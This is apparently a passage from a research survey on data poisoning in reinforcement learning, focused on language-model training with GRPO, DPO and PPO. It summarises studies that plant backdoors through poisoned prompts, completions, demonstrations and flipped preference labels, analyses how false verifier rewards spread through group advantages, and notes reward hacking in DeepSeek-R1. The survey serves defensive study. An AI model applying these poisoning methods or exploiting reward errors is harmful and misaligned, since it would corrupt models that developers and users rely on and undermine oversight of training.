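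Looking at whole trajectories lets the discriminator use the order of the records, for example to detect shuffled states. But a false step can lose weight only if the good steps around it do too. Karpoora Sundara Pandian and Baheri prove bounds on the policy's error, but these depend on the discriminator's unknown error, so a defender cannot compute a certificate from them. They describe the bounds as independent of the share of corrupted trajectories, although with a maximum weight of 2 this is true only up to a share of one half.

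On four simulated robot tasks, the weighted policy kept over 80% of its clean performance with up to 60% of trajectories corrupted. The corruptions were noise in the states or actions, shuffled next states and reversed rewards. None of them was designed to fool the discriminator, and reversed rewards are a weak test because cloning does not use rewards. With noise in the actions of every trajectory, the weighted policy still scored over 10,000 on HalfCheetah, compared with about 2,500 for ordinary cloning. That difference is hard to attribute to the weights, because weighting cannot recover clean actions from a dataset that has none.

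### Agents that would go on to collect different data

COPA and MuCD both compare agents trained on two fixed datasets that differ in a limited number of units. That limit does not hold in online RL, because one false record can change the agent's behavior and therefore every record it collects afterward.

Voting could still work if each agent learned in its own copy of the environment. With 50 such agents, corrupting one training run could change only one vote. But the defender would need many times as much interaction with the environment, and an attacker who could alter the simulator behind all the copies would affect every agent.

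Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, certify learners against an attacker who watches them and adapts. The learner updates its parameters θ after each data point, and with a fixed probability that point comes from the attacker, who has seen everything so far. Bose and colleagues treat learning itself as a Markov decision process. Its states are the learner's parameters, and its actions are the attacker's choices of poisoned points. For any function λ of the parameters, the attacker's average gain in the long run is at most the largest value, over all θ and all permitted poisoned points, of

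E[λ(θ′)] + ℓ(θ) − λ(θ)

where θ′ stands for the parameters after the next update and ℓ(θ) for the attacker's gain when the parameters are θ. The defender looks for a λ that makes this bound as low as possible. Bose and colleagues show how to do so for estimating an average and for linear classifiers.

In their setting, the attacker responds to the learner, but the clean data always come from the same distribution. The inequality would still hold if the clean data depended on θ, as they do in online RL, as long as the state of the process also included the current state of the environment. But to compute the bound, the defender would have to know what data every possible policy would collect, and find the maximum over all the parameters of a neural network.

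## Evidence from training language models with reinforcement learning

A language model that learns by RL collects its own data, because it writes the text it trains on. *Trajectory-Aware Policy Optimization* (2026) gives the standard description, in which the state is the prompt plus the tokens (words or pieces of words) written so far, the action is the next token, and the trajectory is the complete response, or completion. On reasoning tasks, the only reward usually comes at the end.

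States within a completion depend on each other as strongly as possible, since each one contains all the earlier ones. Separate completions are much less dependent. Two answers from the same version of a model to the same prompt are independent draws from one distribution. Treating the whole completion as a single action therefore removes most of the sequential problem. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) accordingly calls the MDP behind preference fine-tuning degenerate, and contrasts it with training agents that act in a changing environment they can only partly observe.

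Outsiders can reach the training data in several ways. Developers often take prompts from public datasets, and they may buy or crowdsource preference labels, which record which of two responses is better. Those who share the work with other people's computers train on completions that strangers supply. Companies that sell RL as a service let customers provide the environment and the reward code. In *Bait*, Huang, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) showed that such a customer could undo a model's safety training for as little as $20. As a defence, they propose that the service probe the reward function. But their attacker controls the whole task, so the result doesn't show how much harm a small share of false data can do.

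### One false reward in a group of eight

Most of the studies below use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The model writes several completions to the same prompt, and each receives a reward r_i. The advantage of completion i is

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Training makes every token of a completion more likely if the completion's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. The group's mean reward replaces the critic network that PPO uses.

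Suppose a verifier, a program that checks final answers, gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The model writes eight completions and only one is correct. The mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.331, so the correct completion has an advantage of 0.875/0.331 = 2.65 and each of the others has −0.38. The table shows the effect of a single false verdict.

| Verdicts | Correct completion | One wrong completion | Other six |
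|---|---|---|---|
| All true | 2.65 | −0.38 | −0.38 |
| The one wrong completion marked right | 1.73 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| The correct completion marked wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |

One false reward therefore changes the training signal of all eight completions. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) gives the advantage of a completion marked right as √(number marked wrong / number marked right), which is √7 in the first row and √3 in the second. The effects of several false rewards are not additive. A second one in the same group would lower the correct completion's advantage from 1.73 to 1.29, about half the drop the first one caused.

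This coupling comes from the learner's arithmetic, not from the order of the data. The eight completions are independent draws, and a supervised learner that standardised its labels within each batch would have the same problem. An attacker or defender may therefore be unable to assess a record by itself even when trajectories are uncorrelated.

### Errors that a whole group shares

Averaging over a group should dilute a single error if the errors are independent. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, tested for independence in 24,998 groups of eight answers to mathematical problems. The correlation between verifier errors within a group was 0.53, which makes eight verdicts equivalent to only 8/(1 + 7 × 0.53) = 1.7 independent ones. Some of the correlation may come from the difficulty of the prompt, which all eight answers share.

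Shared errors can nevertheless do less harm than separate ones. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained models to write short programs and randomly reversed the test results with a probability of 10%. One model's final score was 0.884 after clean training, 0.883 after reversals for whole groups, 0.863 after reversals for single completions, and 0.852 after reversals of individual test results. The last two scores are averages of only two runs.

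Reversing every reward in a group changes the sign of each advantage but not its size. If this happens with probability p, the expected advantage is (1 − 2p) times the clean one, so it still has the right sign when p is below one half. Groups in which all completions earn the same reward may also matter. Xin found that about two thirds of groups were of this kind. The model learns nothing from these groups, even if all their rewards are reversed. But a single false reward in a group of eight wrong answers gives one of them an advantage of 2.65.

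Here correlation between errors helps the learner only because the errors are random. An attacker who can choose which rewards to falsify has no reason to reverse all the rewards in a group.

### Errors that the model learns to trigger

According to a derivation in *Rate or Fate?* (2026), GRPO improves a model trained with an unreliable verifier as long as the verifier accepts right answers more often than wrong ones. The derivation treats the two acceptance rates as fixed, but the model's learning can change them.

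Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of verifier errors and concluded that the structure of errors matters more than their rate. In one study, reversing the rewards for 40% of questions lowered a model's accuracy in mathematics only from 75.9% to 72.0%. In another, on arithmetic tasks, accuracy was 85.6% with a correct verifier but 0.6% with one that wrongly accepted any answer containing a particular word.

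The difference comes from feedback, because a model can learn to write a word that earns false rewards but cannot learn to cause random errors. As it writes the word more often, the share of false rewards in its data grows. The penalties in Xu and colleagues' attack had the opposite effect, and the share of corrupted steps shrank.

However, Gupta and Joshi report that a model cannot exploit the bonus if it is too weak to produce the rewarded pattern, and that one model did not exploit a pattern that earned the false reward only half the time. They also note that nobody had yet studied how verifier errors affect training for long agentic tasks, where delayed consequences should matter most.

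### Completions from untrusted machines

*Hail to the Thief* (Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen, 2025) tests attacks on a decentralised form of GRPO in which several machines generate completions, exchange them as text, and each train a separate model on the whole collection. In the main tests, the attacker supplied a quarter of the completions. These had correct final answers but also contained unwanted text, such as an irrelevant phrase or false arithmetic.

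The verifier correctly rewarded right answers, but GRPO gives every token in a completion the same advantage, so the honest models also learned the unwanted content. After about 40 rounds, nearly all of their completions contained the irrelevant phrase. The false arithmetic reached about 90%, and an attack on computer code reached just over 50%.

Blagoev and colleagues also calculated how the effect depends on the attacker's share of a group, x. If only the poisoned completions earn a reward, their combined weight in the update is

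x × √((1 − x)/x) = √(x(1 − x))

This is largest, at 0.5, when the poisoned completions make up half the group, and is still 0.4 when they make up a fifth. It falls if honest completions also earn rewards. In a group of eight with four right answers, for example, each has an advantage of only 1. Poison of this kind is therefore most effective on problems the model rarely solves.

Concentrating the poison seemed to help the attacker. When the share of poisoned data was very low, an attack that added a few completions to every group failed, while one that supplied entire groups for prompts the attacker chose was still nearly as effective as at higher shares. But these tests used different attacks, so the arrangement of the poison may not be the only reason for the difference.

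One defence used another language model to judge each completion and withhold the reward from any that looked malicious. This stopped the irrelevant phrase and the unwanted code. The false arithmetic spread at first, but after about 50 rounds the honest models began to unlearn it. Feedback can therefore also help a defender here, once the false content no longer earns a reward. The judge could not stop an attack that made correct answers needlessly long.

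### Poison in successive training stages

Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, assume that the developer's computers are secure but the datasets are not. Their models first learn from demonstrations by supervised fine-tuning and then from preference labels. The researchers use the labels either to train a reward model for PPO, during which the language model writes new text, or to run direct preference optimization (DPO), which fits the language model to a fixed set of comparisons.

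Poisoning 2% of the refusal demonstrations planted a backdoor that worked more than 90% of the time. Preference training on clean data, by either method, then reduced its success rate to almost zero. But the backdoor remained, and poisoned preference data could reactivate it.

With DPO, reversing 1.5% of the labels was enough for 92.8% success without any poisoned demonstrations. Reversing 1% of the labels and poisoning 0.5% of the refusal demonstrations gave 100%. With PPO, reversing 5% of the labels had almost no effect without poisoned demonstrations, but the combination worked on the larger models. (The results for the smallest model are unclear, because the text calls it entirely resistant while a figure caption attributes successful attacks to it.)

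Feedback likely explains the contrast. In PPO, a poisoned reward model can reinforce only what the language model writes, and a model that always refuses never writes the harmful text that would earn the false reward. Poisoned demonstrations make it write some of that text. DPO doesn't have this limit because its dataset already contains both the preferred and rejected responses. If this explanation is right, feedback protects the model from an attacker who controls only the rewards, but not if someone has also poisoned an earlier stage. Sanderson and colleagues did not test this explanation, and the two methods differ in other ways, such as PPO's separate reward model.

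They did not run experiments on GRPO. In an appendix, they call it "essentially robust to preference data poisoning by construction" because a fixed rule supplies the rewards and training uses no outside preference labels. They exclude decentralised training because they assume the computers are trusted.

That argument is about the source of the reward, not GRPO itself. The original version of GRPO, in *DeepSeekMath*, used a learned reward model. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes training a model using GRPO with rule-based rewards for reasoning and learned reward models for general questions. The reward model for helpfulness was trained on 66,000 preference pairs, with labels from another DeepSeek model and prompts from open datasets and consenting users. An attacker who could corrupt such labels could also influence training with GRPO.

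### Poison in the prompts alone

Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoors in RLVR*, planted a backdoor in models trained with GRPO and verifiable rewards, without changing the verifier or the completions. They added about 200 poisoned prompts to datasets of 8,000 to 13,000 examples. With the trigger, the rate of harmful responses rose from 9–25% before training to 61–76% afterwards, depending on the model and task. Without the trigger, the models were about as safe as ones trained on clean data.

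This is compatible with Sanderson and colleagues' argument, because a prompt is not a preference label. When a rule checks final answers, an attacker has no labels to reverse, but the rule ignores the rest of the completion. With Guo and colleagues' prompts, correct answers tended to occur together with harmful text, so an accurate verifier rewarded both. In MDP terms, the attacker changed the starting states but not the reward function.

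| Study | What the attacker changes | What the attacker cannot change | Amount of poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blagoev and colleagues | Completions from some machines | The reward rule | 25% of completions in the main tests |
| Sanderson and colleagues | Demonstrations and preference data | The training code and computers | Up to 2% of refusal demonstrations and 5% of preference pairs in the main tests |
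| Guo and colleagues | Prompts | The reward rule and the model's completions | About 200 prompts |

Guo and colleagues report that 200 prompts were enough whatever the size of the dataset, though their three datasets differ in size by a factor of less than two. Souly and colleagues similarly found that a near-constant number of documents is enough to backdoor language models. The model in Guo and colleagues' experiments trains on more poisoned text than the number of prompts suggests. It writes eight completions per prompt in each of five passes through the data, so 200 prompts lead to 8,000 completions.

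The same study makes a rare comparison of supervised learning and RL. On requests similar to those in training, 50 poisoned demonstrations gave a success rate of 67%, about the same as 200 poisoned prompts in RL (69%). On different kinds of harmful task, the success rate was 82% for RL with 200 prompts and 39% for supervised learning with 200 demonstrations. Guo and colleagues suggest that the model memorises particular responses in supervised learning, whereas RL amplifies a range of behaviour that the model already shows occasionally. Poisoning through preference labels and a reward model was the least effective method they compared.

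RL thus needed about four times as many poisoned examples to achieve the narrow goal, but its effect was broader. The examples aren't equivalent, because a demonstration gives the model a harmful response to copy, while a prompt requires it to find one itself. The comparison also uses only one small model, and it cannot separate the effect of feedback from the effects of other differences between the two kinds of training.

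### Preference labels in a fixed dataset

Offline preference training is much closer to the supervised setting, since the dataset is fixed and each comparison has its own prompt. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, analyse DPO for log-linear policies, in which a response's log-probability is a linear function of its features, up to a constant for each prompt. They prove that reversing one label shifts the gradient of the training loss by

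o β [ψ(s,a) − ψ(s,a′)]

where s is the prompt, a and a′ are the two responses, ψ gives their features, o is +1 or −1 depending on the original label, and β is a constant of the training method. The shift does not depend on the model's current parameters or on any other label, so the effects of several reversals simply add up. In GRPO, by contrast, the effect of a false reward depends on the other rewards in its group and on what the model has learned so far.

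This gives a lower limit on the number of reversals in a successful attack. If no feature vector is longer than 1, one reversal can shift the gradient by at most 2β. To make the learner adopt a chosen policy exactly, the attacker must cancel the clean gradient at that policy. If that gradient has length 10 and β is 0.1, the attacker needs at least 50 reversals.

Even here, deciding whether any set of labels has the required total is NP-hard in general. Sun and colleagues' online poisoning problem is also NP-hard, so a problem can be this hard without trajectories or feedback. For neural networks, the shift generally depends on the current parameters, and the shifts no longer add exactly.

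### Deployed systems

All of these attacks were demonstrations by researchers, and none was a case of an outsider poisoning the RL training of a deployed model. Blagoev and colleagues wrote in 2025 that a few decentralised RL systems were running as tests, but they knew of none that was active and paid its participants. Such a system would give attackers both access and a motive.

*DeepSeek-R1* documents a related problem that arose without an attacker. Its developers found that longer training on the learned preference reward could lead to reward hacking, in which a model earns high rewards without doing what its designers want. They used that reward only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage. A major developer's model can therefore learn to exploit errors in its reward, and an attacker who plants such errors would rely on this.

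An absence of known attacks would be weak evidence of safety, because a backdoor leaves ordinary behaviour almost unchanged and outsiders can rarely inspect a company's training data. If someone thinks there is a 20% chance that an attack has already succeeded, and a 10% chance that the public would learn of a successful attack, then hearing of none should lower the first estimate only to about 18%. The absence also wouldn't show that correlated data protect RL systems, since attackers may have lacked access or found easier targets.
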